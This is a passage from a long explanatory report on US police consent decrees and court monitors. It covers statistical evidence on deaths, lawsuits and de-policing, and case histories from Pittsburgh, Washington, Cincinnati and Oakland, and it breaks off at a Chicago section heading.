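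In May 2007, while the Los Angeles department was under the decree, its officers used batons and foam projectiles on a largely peaceful immigration rally in MacArthur Park, injuring demonstrators and journalists. Cleveland's department later failed in a similar way. Both departments had improved their handling of everyday encounters, but their responses to large crowds showed that much work remained.

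### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Comparing a city with itself holds its size, its history and much of its police force roughly constant, but other things changed during the decrees. In Los Angeles, Bratton took over in October 2002, sixteen months after the decree began, and brought a new management style. Stone and colleagues credited both strong leadership and strong oversight, and their data could not separate their effects. Crime was falling in many other large cities as well. Cleveland got body cameras during its decree, and its mayor had asked for the investigation, so its leaders may have been readier to change than they were in 2004. Studies that compare many departments can remove some of these influences, because a national trend affects cities with and without a decree.

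Timing also exaggerates success, because federal investigators arrive after a run of terrible incidents and the following years would often be calmer anyway. Neither city has a good baseline for the outcome that matters most. The Harvard force figures for Los Angeles begin in 2004, three years into the decree, and Cleveland's 97% has no earlier figure to compare it with.

The Cleveland comparison is also limited because the city's two agreements differed in several ways at once. The second was broader and longer, and it added a monitor and a judge. A memorandum covering the same eleven areas, with a monitor but no court, might have achieved much of the same improvement. But it probably would not have survived 2026, when the city and the Justice Department both wanted to end the decree and only the judge kept it in force.

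The failures of voluntary reform are easier to establish than the successes of court orders. To show that a decree reduced police use of force, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They don't need that estimate to see that Cleveland's complaints office had the same faults in 2014 as in 2004, or that Los Angeles went a decade without the tracking system it needed. Specific orders by a judge can also have effects that are clear without an estimate. The monitor in Cleveland regained access to the police databases in March 2024 because Judge Oliver ordered it.

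## Hundreds of departments compared: do decrees and monitors reduce deaths and lawsuits?

Researchers can estimate how many people police would have killed without a court order by following many departments, including ones the Justice Department left alone. Goh (2020) made the first such estimate in *Going Local*, which covers more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 36 had some federal involvement under the 1994 law.

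Official figures probably missed about half of the people police killed in those years, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, an independent database that goes back to 2000. Volunteers and researchers built it from press reports and public records requests. It includes deaths from car chases and physical force as well as gunshots, so a stricter shooting rule could affect only part of the total. Because federal investigations tend to increase press coverage, the count may also be more complete in the cities investigated, which would hide part of any real decline there.

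### How to estimate deaths that did not happen

Goh used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose police in one city killed an average of 8 people a year before federal investigators arrived, and yearly killings by the comparison departments then rose 25%, from 400 to 500. If the city's killings had risen at the same rate, its police would have killed 10 people a year afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between 10 and the actual number.

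expected deaths = deaths before × (comparison deaths after ÷ comparison deaths before) = 8 × (500 ÷ 400) = 10

estimated effect = (actual deaths − expected deaths) ÷ expected deaths

If the city's police actually killed 7.1 people a year, the effect is −29%, even though the city's count fell by only 11%. If they killed 18.5 a year, the effect is +85%. The method's name comes from the simplest version, which subtracts the change in the comparison departments from the change in the city. Ratios are easier to follow here because Goh reports percentages.

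The calculation removes anything that affected all departments alike, such as a national rise in violence. It also removes lasting differences between cities by comparing each city with its own past. But it is accurate only if deaths in the investigated city would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the comparison departments. That is a strong assumption, because most of the 900 departments had never drawn federal attention.

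The estimated effect of a policy can depend on the comparison group. Goh (2020), in *The Evaluation Of Policy Measures To Reduce Police Use Of Force*, also studied one department's training in how to calm confrontations. Officers who took the course used serious force about as often as colleagues who had not, but the department's rate of serious force fell by about 40% compared with other agencies in the same state. The training could have changed habits across the whole department, but the drop could also come from something else that changed there at the same time.

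### Fewer deaths with monitors, more after letters

The results differed sharply according to what the Justice Department did, as Goh explained in a summary for the London School of Economics.

| Federal action | Estimated change in deaths | What 10 expected deaths become |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% lower | 7.3 |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% lower | 7.1 |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change | No clear difference from 10 |
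| Technical assistance letter | 85% higher | 18.5 |

The monitor mattered more than the decree, judging by these figures. That fits Cleveland, where the monitoring team noticed that reviews of serious force had weakened. But "no significant change" means only that Goh could not tell the change apart from chance. Few decrees lack a monitor, and a moderate effect is easy to miss in such a small group of departments.

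The figures for investigations and monitors should not be added together, because every department with a monitor had first been investigated. If both measure the fall from the same starting level, most of the improvement came early and the monitor helped preserve it.

In Chicago, the apparent effect of police reform depends on the starting date. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* (Lehman 2023), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, compared five counts of killings by the city's police. Most fell steeply from about 2015 and changed little after the decree took effect in March 2019. The reform therefore looks very successful when measured from the start of the federal investigation in December 2015, but ineffective when measured from the decree. The investigation began less than two weeks after the city released video of an officer killing 17-year-old Laquan McDonald, which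 set off months of protests. The protests, the investigation and the city's own reforms all came within about a year of each other, so a count of deaths cannot separate their effects.

### Departments chosen after a bad year

Federal investigations usually follow a notorious use of force, and some follow a run of them. This can make a useless reform look effective. A department whose officers kill an average of 6 people a year might, by chance, have a year in which they kill 10, prompting a federal investigation. If deaths return to 6 the next year, they will have fallen by 40% even though no policy changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

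If deaths vary purely by chance around an average of 6 a year, a department will have 10 or more in about one year in twelve. In any given year, around eight of 100 such departments would have that many. Comparison departments don't solve the problem, because they were not chosen for having just had a bad year.

A longer record before the investigation reduces the error. If the bad year is the only earlier year, the false improvement is 40%. Adding one normal year brings the earlier average to 8 and the false improvement to 25%. With four normal years, the average is 6.8 and the false improvement is 12%. Goh's data start in 2000, so cities that came under federal oversight early have few earlier years to average. Los Angeles entered its decree about a year and a half after the data begin.

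Goh's 27% and 29% are both within the range that this error could produce. But the error is probably smaller than in the imaginary department, because one notorious killing can bring in federal investigators even in a year when the total number of killings is ordinary. In Seattle, the complaint that led to the 2011 federal investigation cited an officer who stopped his car and, about five seconds later, shot John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver.

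Researchers can check for the problem by leaving out the year that prompted the investigation, or by comparing investigated departments with others that had equally bad years but were never investigated. There should be many of these, because the Justice Department cannot investigate every department that meets its criteria.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the 85% rise after technical assistance letters, because it pushes deaths down after a bad year.

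### Who gets a letter and who gets a decree

Goh suggested that police departments may see a letter as a minor reprimand and carry on as before. That would explain why deaths did not fall, but not why they nearly doubled relative to the expected number. Either the letters made policing worse, perhaps because departments concluded that the federal government would do nothing more, or deaths were already rising in the departments that received them.

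The choice between a letter and a decree depended heavily on who was president. *Police Reform by Decree* (Johnson and Kennedy, 2023) is a critical report for the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, which defends police officers. It found that eight of the ten investigations of large local agencies opened by the Obama administration ended in consent decrees, compared with three of eight under Clinton and George W. Bush combined.

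This partly helps the comparison, because letters under Bush also went to departments with severe problems, such as Cleveland and Miami. If they had gone only to departments with mild problems, the two groups would have differed from the start. But it also means that letters cluster in the early 2000s and decrees in the 2010s, when decrees were also more demanding. Agreements averaged more than 20 reforms under Obama, compared with 14.5 under Clinton and 12 under Bush. A 29% drop may therefore be much weaker evidence about short decrees than about long, detailed ones with a monitor.

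Cleveland shows how timing can distort the result for letters. The city's worst run of police shootings had begun by the time federal lawyers sent their letter in 2002, but much of it came afterwards. If a study counts those later shootings as following the letter, the letter looks harmful even if it had no effect.

### How few deaths the estimates rest on

Even in cities with serious problems, police kill so few people each year that the count varies a lot by chance. A department expected to have 10 deaths a year will have 7 or fewer in about one year in five without any reform, so a single year at that level is weak evidence that a reform worked. Five years in a row with 7 deaths each would be strong evidence, because a total of 35 or fewer, when 50 are expected, would occur by chance only around 2% of the time.

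Most departments have far fewer than 10 deaths a year. Cleveland averaged about two fatal police shootings a year from 2000 to 2014. At that rate, an 85% increase is fewer than two extra deaths a year. Even without an increase, the department would have four or more deaths in about one year in seven by chance.

The main advantage of a study like Goh's is that combining departments makes the estimates steadier. But only 36 departments had any federal involvement, and they are divided among those with letters, monitored decrees, unmonitored decrees, and investigations that led to nothing further. Each figure in the table is therefore based on a fraction of the 36, and two or three unusual cities could change it. The finding about letters is the most fragile of the four because it is large and surprising and has no convincing explanation. The finding that monitored departments did better is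 more believable because the effect is smaller and agrees with what happened in individual cities.

Other research suggests that legal pressure can work slowly. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians*, Cox, Cunningham and Ortega (2024) studied a different kind of legal threat, lawsuits over hiring. Their event study lines up cities by the year the threat began and tracks outcomes before and after. Police killings of non-white people fell in the long run, and departments were still more diverse 25 years later. A 17-year study would mostly miss a change that builds up over decades, especially in cities whose decrees came near the end of the study.

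### Lawsuits

Lawsuits against the police are more common than deaths, so researchers can see changes in them sooner. In *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) used data from 1990 to 2013 to study 23 places that the Justice Department had targeted. They counted suits under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. All 23 departments eventually came under an agreement, so the study does not compare troubled departments with healthy ones.

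The three researchers found that federal intervention was associated with modest reductions in new lawsuits. Improving Police (2017), a blog on police reform, quotes a press report that put the largest average reduction in the risk of a suit at 36%, usually while the decree was in effect. That means at best about 64 suits where 100 would have been expected. According to the key findings in *John L. Worrall*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's page about one of the researchers, the protection may not last. The histories of Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati help to show whether it does.

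The study doesn't isolate the effect of a court order, because it counts some weaker agreements as "consent decrees." Washington's was a memorandum of agreement. Cleveland, also among the 23, had only a one-year memorandum from 2004 during the study period. Its consent decree came two years after the data end.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. Walker's main criticism is that Section 1983 cases are a tiny fraction of police litigation and are not representative of serious misconduct. Reform can raise or lower the number of suits. Injured people's lawyers can use a published federal finding as evidence, which may encourage suits, while a better complaints office may give people another way to seek redress. Many suits are filed long after the incident, so those filed in a decree's first year often concern conduct from before it.

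Selection matters at least as much for lawsuits as for deaths. Federal lawyers read court records when they decide whom to investigate, so they are likely to pick a department when it is facing an unusual number of suits. The number would then fall somewhat even without a decree. The same caution applies to Los Angeles, where Walker reports that the cost of settling civil rights suits fell from $13.1 million in 2002 to $3.3 million in 2006. The 2002 figure came soon after the Rampart scandal, which probably brought a wave of claims.

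### Did police simply do less?

Critics of federal oversight argue that it increases crime because officers who fear punishment stop fewer people. Johnson and Kennedy accept that some agencies may still need federal intervention, but they argue that decrees overload officers with paperwork, lower morale and discourage active policing. If officers do pull back, deaths could fall simply because they meet fewer people, rather than because they treat people better.

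Both sides of the debate over decrees have published simple before-and-after comparisons that don't settle it. The Center for American Progress (2021), a liberal think tank, found that violent crime fell in ten places that completed reform agreements. *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), published by the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police officers' group, compared average crime in the three years before and after decrees in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland. It blamed the decrees for sharp rises in violent crime in many places. Neither comparison accounts for crime trends elsewhere. The think tank counted only cities that had finished their reforms, which leaves out those that struggled. The officers' group looked at decrees from 2012 to 2015, so its "after" years include 2015 and 2016, when violent crime rose across the country.

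Devi and Fryer (2020) separated investigations that followed a widely shared incident of police violence from those that did not. According to Campbell's summary of their results in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (2025), police activity fell and crime rose after investigations that followed such an incident, while after the others police activity did not change and crime fell. Devi and Fryer estimated that there were almost 900 extra homicides after the first group of investigations.

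If the 900 figure is right and the investigations caused the deaths, the harm far exceeds any benefit in Goh's study. But the cities with the notorious incidents also had mass protests and a collapse in trust, which could have made officers withdraw or discouraged residents from calling the police. Ba and Rivera (2024) argue that earlier research mixed up the effects of oversight with those of public outrage. They found that oversight without outrage can reduce misconduct without changing crime or the amount of policing.

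Campbell's own study looked at Seattle, where the 2011 investigation began without much public outrage. Campbell measured the months of the investigation separately from the reforms that followed, so the results show the effect of scrutiny before anyone imposed new rules. The study compared neighborhoods where policing changed by different amounts, and compared Seattle with a weighted average of other cities that resembled it before the investigation.

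Seattle officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative, with larger cuts in minority neighborhoods. Campbell detected no effect on serious crime and could rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops before the investigation but more than 90% of the reduction, so officers mostly gave up stops that may have done little to prevent crime. Officers also wrote arrest reports that were 42 words (26%) longer, perhaps to protect themselves against criticism.

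Police activity does not always fall under oversight. In Los Angeles, the increase in stops between 2002 and 2008 came to 39%.

Seattle's figures give a rough idea of how much of the decline in deaths a withdrawal could explain. Stops that officers initiated themselves were nearly 40% of the incidents they handled, so a 24% cut in those stops reduces the total by about 10%. If each encounter stayed as dangerous as before, deaths would also fall by about 10%, much less than the 27% decline Goh found after investigations. A withdrawal much larger than Seattle's could explain the whole decline. If the withdrawal was moderate, most of the decline would come from better conduct, chance, or federal investigators having arrived after an unusually bad year.

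## Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati: what happened after oversight ended

Once a judge or the Justice Department releases a police department from federal oversight, its reforms become self-set commitments again, which a new chief can drop. Research comparing hundreds of departments mostly covers what happens after federal lawyers arrive. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, followed three departments for four to ten years after their release.

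### Three departments out of eleven

Between 1994 and 2008, 24 jurisdictions came under federal reform agreements, and 11 reached substantial compliance. Of those 11, only Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati were willing or able to give Chanin data on results. The other eight include Cleveland, which relapsed after its voluntary agreement. A department that has let its reforms lapse has little reason to share its records, so these three may look better than all 11 would.

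Chanin tracked how often officers used force, how many complaints people made against them, how often the department disciplined them, how many officers got hurt, and how many lawsuits the city lost or settled. Chanin also used crime rates to check whether the streets had simply become more dangerous, looked for major scandals, and interviewed monitors, police leaders and city officials.

Chanin's study could show whether things got better or worse after oversight ended, but it draws no conclusions about why, mainly because the records were so poor. Cincinnati's complaints authority began collecting data in 2005, three years into the reforms. Washington changed its definition of force between 1998 and 2005. Only Washington had figures on lawsuits. The study also had few reliable numbers from before the reforms and no comparison departments.

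| | Pittsburgh | Washington | Cincinnati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agreement | Consent decree | Memorandum with a monitor | Memorandum with a monitor |
| Years of oversight | 1997–2002 | 2001–2008 | 2002–2007 |
| Complaints after release | Rose | Rose sharply | Fell |
| Recorded force after release | Rose once the chief left | Fell, then rose in 2012 | Kept falling |
| Lawsuits after release | No figures | Stayed low | No figures |

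### Pittsburgh: intact after one year

Pittsburgh's decree required officers to report every use of force, traffic stop and search. The department fed these reports into a computer system that flagged officers whose records stood out from those of their peers. The Vera Institute, a research organization in New York, studied Pittsburgh's police in the decree's fifth year and credited much of the department's progress to the chief, Robert McNeilly, and to the monitor's guidance.

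Vera's researchers returned in March 2003, six months after the court lifted most of the decree, and stayed for a year. Davis, Henderson and Ortiz (2005), in *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?*, found the reforms still in place. Supervisors still had to check the computer system every day, and commanders went through flagged officers one by one in front of the chief each quarter. The department had taken over the monitor's inspections, with a lieutenant opening about a fifth of the personnel files at each station. It did all this during a budget crisis that cut the force from 1,175 officers to 915 before the city rehired most of those it had laid off.

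The city's complaints office, which was separate from the police department, had done much worse. It had a backlog of 380 cases in 2002, and the court kept it under the decree after releasing the police. The office cleared the backlog by the court's February 2003 deadline, with a new director and six borrowed investigators.

Davis and colleagues also found that many officers resented the decree. The police union had opposed it and had no part in negotiating it. Of 129 officers who filled in an anonymous survey, 54% agreed that the reforms had made officers more accountable, but most also said the reforms had made officers less proactive. Officers in discussion groups said the city had "sold out" the rank and file. Nine Black officers who met separately were much more positive, and several said that discipline now applied to white and Black officers alike.

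### Pittsburgh: what changed later

A one-year check turned out to be too short. Civilians made an average of 556 allegations of misconduct a year under the decree and 822 a year in the six years after it, an increase of 48%. Those averages overstate the change after the decree ended, because allegations had been rising since 1998, while it was still in force. The civilian review board that counted them had opened only in 1997, and some of the early growth may have come from people learning that it existed.

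The figures on force are harder to explain away. Officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012, although crime was falling. Discipline declined steadily over the same decade. Assaults on officers also rose, which might mean that residents had become more violent, but one struggle can produce both a report of force and a report of an assault, so the two counts aren't independent.

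The rise in force began more than three years after the monitor left and coincided with McNeilly's departure. Bob O'Connor, a longtime political opponent of McNeilly, became mayor in January 2006 and replaced him as chief. McNeilly offered to stay and help the next chief settle in, but O'Connor's spokesperson replied that the reforms were "a matter of public record". Chanin notes that many of the department's worst problems came after the change of chief, but does not claim that the change caused the decline.

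Protesters at the September 2009 G-20 summit in Pittsburgh later sued, claiming that police had surrounded them and arrested them for failing to leave. The decree had not covered crowd control, so the arrests are weak evidence of backsliding. The city's reaction when the civilian review board tried to investigate is better evidence. The mayor's office went to court to keep the documents from the board and eventually won. During the dispute, Mayor Luke Ravenstahl replaced five of the board's seven members.

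Early in 2010 three undercover Pittsburgh officers allegedly beat Jordan Miles, an 18-year-old honor student who had run from them because he thought they were robbers. Federal prosecutors decided they lacked the evidence to charge the officers, who went back to work. In 2013 prosecutors charged Nathan Harper, who had been chief since 2006, with diverting city money, and he went to prison. The next mayor, Bill Peduto, said in 2014 that the department was "on the verge of another consent decree".

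### Washington: more complaints, fewer lawsuits

When Washington's agreement ended in June 2008, the monitor praised the police department as a model for the country. Allegations of misconduct had been rising by about 15% a year under the agreement, to 771 in 2007. They jumped to 1,063 in 2008 and rose to 1,259 in 2009.

Complaint counts are ambiguous because they depend on two things, how often officers mistreat people and how many of those people complain:

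complaints = incidents of misconduct × share of people who complain

Suppose officers mistreat 200 people a year and one in ten complains, which makes 20 complaints. A reform then cuts the number of people mistreated to 150 but also lets people complain by phone, so that one in five complains. Complaints rise by half, to 30, although misconduct has fallen by a quarter. Most federal agreements make complaining easier, so a rise in complaints in the first few years may be a sign that the reform is working.

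Chanin accepted that easier filing might explain the rise in complaints during Washington's reforms, but doubted that it explained the jump afterwards, because the new process was by then several years old. If misconduct stayed level from 2007 to 2009, the share of people complaining must have grown by 63% in two years. That is possible, but Chanin found nothing that would account for it.

Recorded uses of force rose 162% between 2005 and 2007, while the monitor was still there, then dropped steeply in 2008 and 2009, just as allegations of excessive force spiked. Record-keeping that improved and then worsened could explain much of both changes. Even at the end of monitoring, the department was completing 86% to 91% of its force reports, which the monitor called "quite high" in its final report, although the standard was 95%. Officers may have filed fewer reports once nobody outside the department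 was reading them. The figures would also look the same if officers had used less force but treated people worse in other ways, and Chanin's data can't separate the two explanations.

Washington's best results after oversight ended were in lawsuits. Powell and colleagues' study of 23 departments left open whether the drop in suits lasts after a decree ends. In Washington it lasted at least two years. Chanin counted suits over police use of force that the city settled or lost. Excluding suits from two mass protests near the start of the reforms, which cost the city $34.4 million, the number of suits fell during the agreement and stayed low afterward, while payouts kept falling. Another 68 suits were unresolved, but Chanin estimated that they would barely change the totals even if the city lost every one. However, suits end some time after the incidents that prompted them, so many of those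 that ended in 2009 and 2010 must concern incidents from when the monitor was still in place.

Police also arrested more than 90 Washington officers between 2009 and 2012. Walker argued that the department's early-warning system should have identified such officers, and that the arrests cast doubt on whether it worked at all.

### Cincinnati's two agreements

In April 2001 a Cincinnati officer shot and killed Timothy Thomas, an unarmed 19-year-old. Thomas was the fifteenth Black man the city's police had killed in about six years, and riots followed. The city signed two agreements the next year. The first was a memorandum with the Justice Department, mainly about the use of force and how the police department held officers accountable. The second, the Collaborative Agreement, settled a federal lawsuit that the Cincinnati Black United Front, an activist group, and the American Civil Liberties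 Union of Ohio had brought over racially biased policing. The police union also signed it.

The Collaborative Agreement went further than federal agreements usually do. It made problem-solving the department's main strategy against crime, so officers were to work with residents on the causes of recurring trouble and rely less on arrests. It created the Citizen Complaint Authority, an independent body that reviews complaints against officers. It also led officers to fill in a "contact card" for each person they stopped, with details such as the person's race and the location. A court-appointed monitor, Saul Green, oversaw the agreement's implementation.

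Between 2002 and 2012, police use of force in Cincinnati fell 46% while crime stayed fairly stable. Force went up and down in the early years, then declined by an average of 11% a year from 2005. These figures imply that officers used force roughly a fifth more often in 2005 than in 2002, so the reforms would have looked like a failure in their third year. The decline continued after federal oversight ended in 2007.

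Complaints fell too. The Complaint Authority investigated 56 allegations of excessive force in 2012, 36% fewer than in 2006. The fall is more convincing because the reforms had let people complain by phone or email, even anonymously, when they once had to go to a police station in person. Chanin concluded that there had been "little or no backsliding".

Chanin's figures stop in 2012, and the record since then is more mixed. In 2017 the city agreed to update the Collaborative Agreement voluntarily, after budget cuts and changes of leadership had weakened parts of it, according to WCBE's *Cincinnati To Update Collaborative Agreement* (2017). The city brought Green back to help, it announced in *City, Community to Voluntarily 'Refresh' Historic Policing Collaborative Agreement*. In January 2018 Green, Brann and colleagues suggested in *The Status of Community Problem Oriented Policing Strategy*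 that the police had abandoned the problem-solving strategy, according to WVXU, the local public radio station. That spring the city's experts saw some progress but found large gaps, according to CityBeat's *Experts* (2018).

### Cincinnati in 2026

Cincinnati police kept using contact cards, and Campaign Zero, an outside group that campaigns against police violence, used them to test whether the police were keeping the agreement's promise of fair treatment. *Contact Cards in Cincinnati* (2026) covers 472,666 people whom the police stopped between 2009 and 2025. Campaign Zero found that in 2025 officers stopped Black people 3.4 times as often as white people, relative to their numbers in the city. Among pedestrians the ratio was 5.4. The pedestrian ratio had been 4.0 in 2009 and close to 1 in 2016, before the update that was supposed to renew the agreement.

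Police stops of Black people fell from about 35,000 in 2009 to 12,500 in 2025 (64%), while stops of white people fell from about 22,000 to 5,000 (77%). Black residents were therefore much less likely to be stopped than in 2009, but the disparity grew because stops of white people fell faster. Some of the decline may be due to officers not recording stops. WVXU's *Outside report alleges racial bias in stops by Cincinnati Police* (2026) describes a Black man whom officers arrested during a sweep of a gas station without filling in a card, and nobody knows how often that happens.

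City officials questioned Campaign Zero's method. Counting people who are Black and another race in the city's Black population lowers the ratio from 3.4 to 3. A police analyst pointed out that the department's data often misplaced busy locations. Comparing drivers with residents is also crude, because many people who drive through a neighborhood live elsewhere. Correcting these problems might reduce the measured disparity, but they are unlikely to explain why it has grown unless the errors changed over time.

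Cincinnati police officers kept filling out cards on their stops long after the legal duty to do so ended in 2008, but the city neglected to analyze them, so an outside group did. Public defenders got the data through records requests and passed them on. A 2018 report commissioned by the city had recommended regular public reporting on progress toward unbiased policing. The city did publish online charts of recent stops, but the city manager, Sheryl Long, declined to tell WVXU why it was not already analyzing the cards.

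Cincinnati recommitted itself to the Collaborative Agreement at a public meeting in July 2026. The interim police chief, Adam Hennie, promised to report on progress and said that if he failed, "you're going to get another police chief". WVXU's *Cincinnati re-commits to Collaborative Agreement amid racial disparity concerns* reports that, by the city's count, 35 of the 52 actions from the 2018 update were complete or in progress. That figure combines finished work with work that has barely begun, eight years after the update. The city had wanted an outside firm's first findings on the police stop data by the end of August, but it did not announce its choice of firm, AH Datalytics, until September (Swartsell 2026, *Cincinnati selects outside firm to review police stop data*).

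### Why some reforms lasted

The strength of the original legal order does not explain the differences among the three cities. Pittsburgh had the only consent decree and the clearest relapse. Cincinnati's agreement with the Justice Department was formally weaker, although the Collaborative Agreement gave the city a second set of obligations.

Leadership matters in every account. *Negotiated Justice?* (Chanin 2011), an earlier and longer study, found that capable police chiefs and steady support from local politicians were critical to sustaining reforms. Pittsburgh lost both in 2006. This dependence on leaders is worrying because it means that reforms last only until the next election or the next chief. Philadelphia's shooting rule disappeared this way in 1974. Cincinnati also changed leaders, and parts of its agreement weakened as a result, but use of force and complaints had kept falling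 for at least five years after oversight ended.

Cincinnati had more people outside the chief's office with a stake in the reforms. In an earlier study, Chanin credits community support and a working relationship between police managers, the union and civil liberties groups. The union had signed the Collaborative Agreement, whereas officers in Pittsburgh told Vera's researchers that the city should have fought the decree or included them in the talks. In 2026, Iris Roley, who co-founded the Black United Front and helped negotiate the agreement, was still urging residents to take part, but by then she was a paid consultant to the city, which may make her less free to criticize it.

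A local oversight board is not enough by itself. Voters created Pittsburgh's review board by referendum, but the mayor could replace its members, and a judge ruled in 2002 that it could not make officers testify. Pittsburgh also gave its monitor data that it did not regularly share with residents, so when the monitor left, the public had little way to notice a decline. In Cincinnati, by contrast, anyone who asked for the contact cards could check them, though no one did so thoroughly until 2026.

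Three cities are too few to confirm any of these explanations, but wider evidence suggests that Pittsburgh was not a fluke. *Evaluating Section 14141* (Chanin 2016) added Los Angeles and Prince George's County, Maryland, and again found that departments improved during oversight but had trouble sustaining the gains. The same problem has appeared outside policing. Arizona's juvenile prisons slipped on suicide prevention and education after federal control ended in 2007, and some scholars blame the end of court supervision for renewed segregation in schools.

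Chanin recommends keeping some outside checks after release. Officers take an abrupt end to mean that the work is finished, and many of them disliked the reforms to begin with. In Los Angeles, the court instead used a 2009 transition agreement that still let it order more federal oversight until the department had dealt with the remaining problems. New Jersey, whose state police had also been under a federal decree, created a state agency that Chanin cites as a model for continued checks. Such an agency costs money every year, but it can notice a change like the one in Pittsburgh in 2006 while there is still time to reverse it.

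## Oakland and Chicago: what a court monitor can and cannot do

Pittsburgh's police used more force in the years after their monitor left, and residents had little way to notice. Oakland's police had a monitor for 23 years, and Chicago's have had one since 2019. These two cases show what a monitor with a judge's backing can find out and get fixed, and the limits of that power.

### How a monitor tests a police department

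Few of the numbered paragraphs in a reform agreement explain how to tell whether the department has done what it promised, so the monitor has to work that out. Barge and colleagues describe in detail how monitors do this. Barge used to be Cleveland's monitor, so the account comes from someone who believes in the work.

Suppose a decree requires thorough investigations of complaints against officers. The monitor turns this requirement into questions that a reviewer can answer from a case file, such as whether the investigator searched properly for witnesses, and discusses them with the city and the Justice Department. Reviewers then fill in the same form for every file, with yes-or-no questions, a score for the whole investigation from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent"), and space to explain the score. Before starting, they may all score the same few cases to see whether they agree.

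The team usually can't read everything, so it draws a random sample. The usual aim is to be 95% confident that the sample's result is within five percentage points of what the team would have found by reading every file. The standard formula for that is:

files to read = 384 ÷ (1 + 383 ÷ total files)

A five-point margin of error requires a sample of 218 files from 500 investigations but only 377 from 20,000, so sampling saves far more work in a large department than in a small one. These sample sizes assume the worst case, in which half the files pass. If about 95% pass, the margin for 218 files out of 500 shrinks to about two points, which is precise enough to tell a department at 95% from one at 85%.

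Monitors sample each level of force separately because serious cases can be rare. If 20 of 500 uses of force were serious, a random sample of 218 would include about nine of them, too few to judge how the department handles its most serious cases. Monitors then adjust the overall figure to account for the separate sampling.

Baltimore's monitors normally accept a compliance rate of 95% or more and reject anything below 85%. Between those rates, they consider how bad the failures were, whether the department caught them itself, and whether its performance is improving. These factors can also override the percentage. A department that handles 96% of its force cases well but ignores a wrongful death might still fail. Some newer decrees rule out a purely numerical test for this reason.

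Finally, the monitor shows a draft to both sides and files the report with the judge. The whole process is slow. Reviewers can't start on last year's cases until the department has finished investigating them, so the oldest cases may be nearly two years old when the report comes out.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses a monitor

The judge appoints the monitor, often after the two sides have agreed on a candidate, and can also dismiss the monitor. The city pays for the monitor but can't do either. Usually, the monitor sends a monthly invoice to the city and the Justice Department, which can question it. The judge then decides whether the invoice is reasonable, and the court pays it from an account that the city must keep funded. An AI company, by contrast, can decide whether to let an outside evaluator in at all.

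Monitors can't run the department, so they don't hire officers, discipline them or set the budget. They give advice, often on the wording of a policy or the content of a training course, but Barge and colleagues warn against advising too much. A monitor who writes the policy ends up assessing their own work, and the department never learns to write one itself.

Court monitors can't fix some problems, such as a shortage of officers, even if they report them every six months. In October 2026 Judge James Bredar praised the progress of Baltimore's police but said he couldn't release them from their consent decree until the department dealt with its shortage of officers and overhauled its discipline system, as Mann reports in *Officer shortage, misconduct cases delay Baltimore consent decree* (2026).

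### Oakland: 51 tasks in 23 years

Oakland came under federal oversight through a private lawsuit. In 2000 a rookie officer reported that a group of colleagues known as the "Riders" were making false arrests, planting evidence and beating people in West Oakland, a predominantly Black area. Prosecutors charged four officers, but one disappeared and juries did not convict the other three. In 2003 the city settled with 119 people who had sued, paying $11 million and agreeing to 51 reforms, called tasks, under the supervision of a federal judge. Because the other party to the agreement was the plaintiffs' lawyers, not the Justice Department, a new president could not abandon it.

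The two sides had planned for the reforms to take about five years. In 2012, with the work unfinished, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Judge Thelton Henderson to put the department into receivership, under which a court-appointed official would have run it in place of the city. Oakland avoided this by accepting a compliance director, who answered to the judge and could give the police chief orders. In 2014 Henderson gave that job to Robert Warshaw, who was already the monitor. The threat of receivership had given the court much more control than a monitor normally has, but it also left Warshaw inspecting a department he was helping to manage.

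The worst setback began in 2015, when an officer killed himself and left a note that pointed to other officers who had sexually exploited a teenage girl. The department's own investigators did little with the case until Henderson intervened in March 2016 and had Warshaw oversee it. The court-appointed lawyers who reviewed the case had no confidence that the department would have handled it properly on its own.

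A routine audit probably would not have exposed this, because even a representative sample of the department's files can't reveal misconduct that nobody recorded. The monitor became useful once the evidence had surfaced in another way, because the judge could then take control of the inquiry away from the department. In a city without a court order, the chief would have decided how thoroughly to investigate.

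By 2022 the department was doing well enough that Judge William Orrick, Henderson's successor on the case, began a one-year trial period before release from oversight. An outside law firm then found that the department had mishandled misconduct by a sergeant who had been in a hit-and-run and had separately fired his gun in an elevator at police headquarters. The Associated Press reports that the chief, LeRonne Armstrong, lost his job in 2023 after an investigation found that he had covered up misconduct. Armstrong denied wrongdoing, and a hearing officer later recommended clearing him. Oversight continued for three more years.

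Changes of leadership probably also slowed the reforms. The current chief, James Beere, who took over in July 2026, is the sixteenth person to lead the department since oversight began. The monitor was a small part of the city's costs, with his firm's contracts totaling roughly $1 million a year. That figure excludes the time that police and city staff spent on the reforms.

In May 2026 the department met all 51 tasks at once for the first time. By September it was no longer meeting one of them, which required it to finish 85% of its investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. Beere said that many of the late cases were complex police shootings. Some civil rights groups asked Orrick to wait at least another year, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose release. On September 29 Orrick said the court should "get out of the way" and ended the oversight.

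Orrick was therefore much less strict than Judge Oliver in Cleveland, who refused to end that city's decree partly because it had not shown two years of compliance. Oakland's police had met every task only four months earlier. But an 85% threshold can be harsh when there are few cases. If a department has 20 serious investigations, a fourth late one puts it below the threshold. Keeping a city under court supervision over one late file would be hard to justify.

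### Chicago: 99% compliant, or 32%

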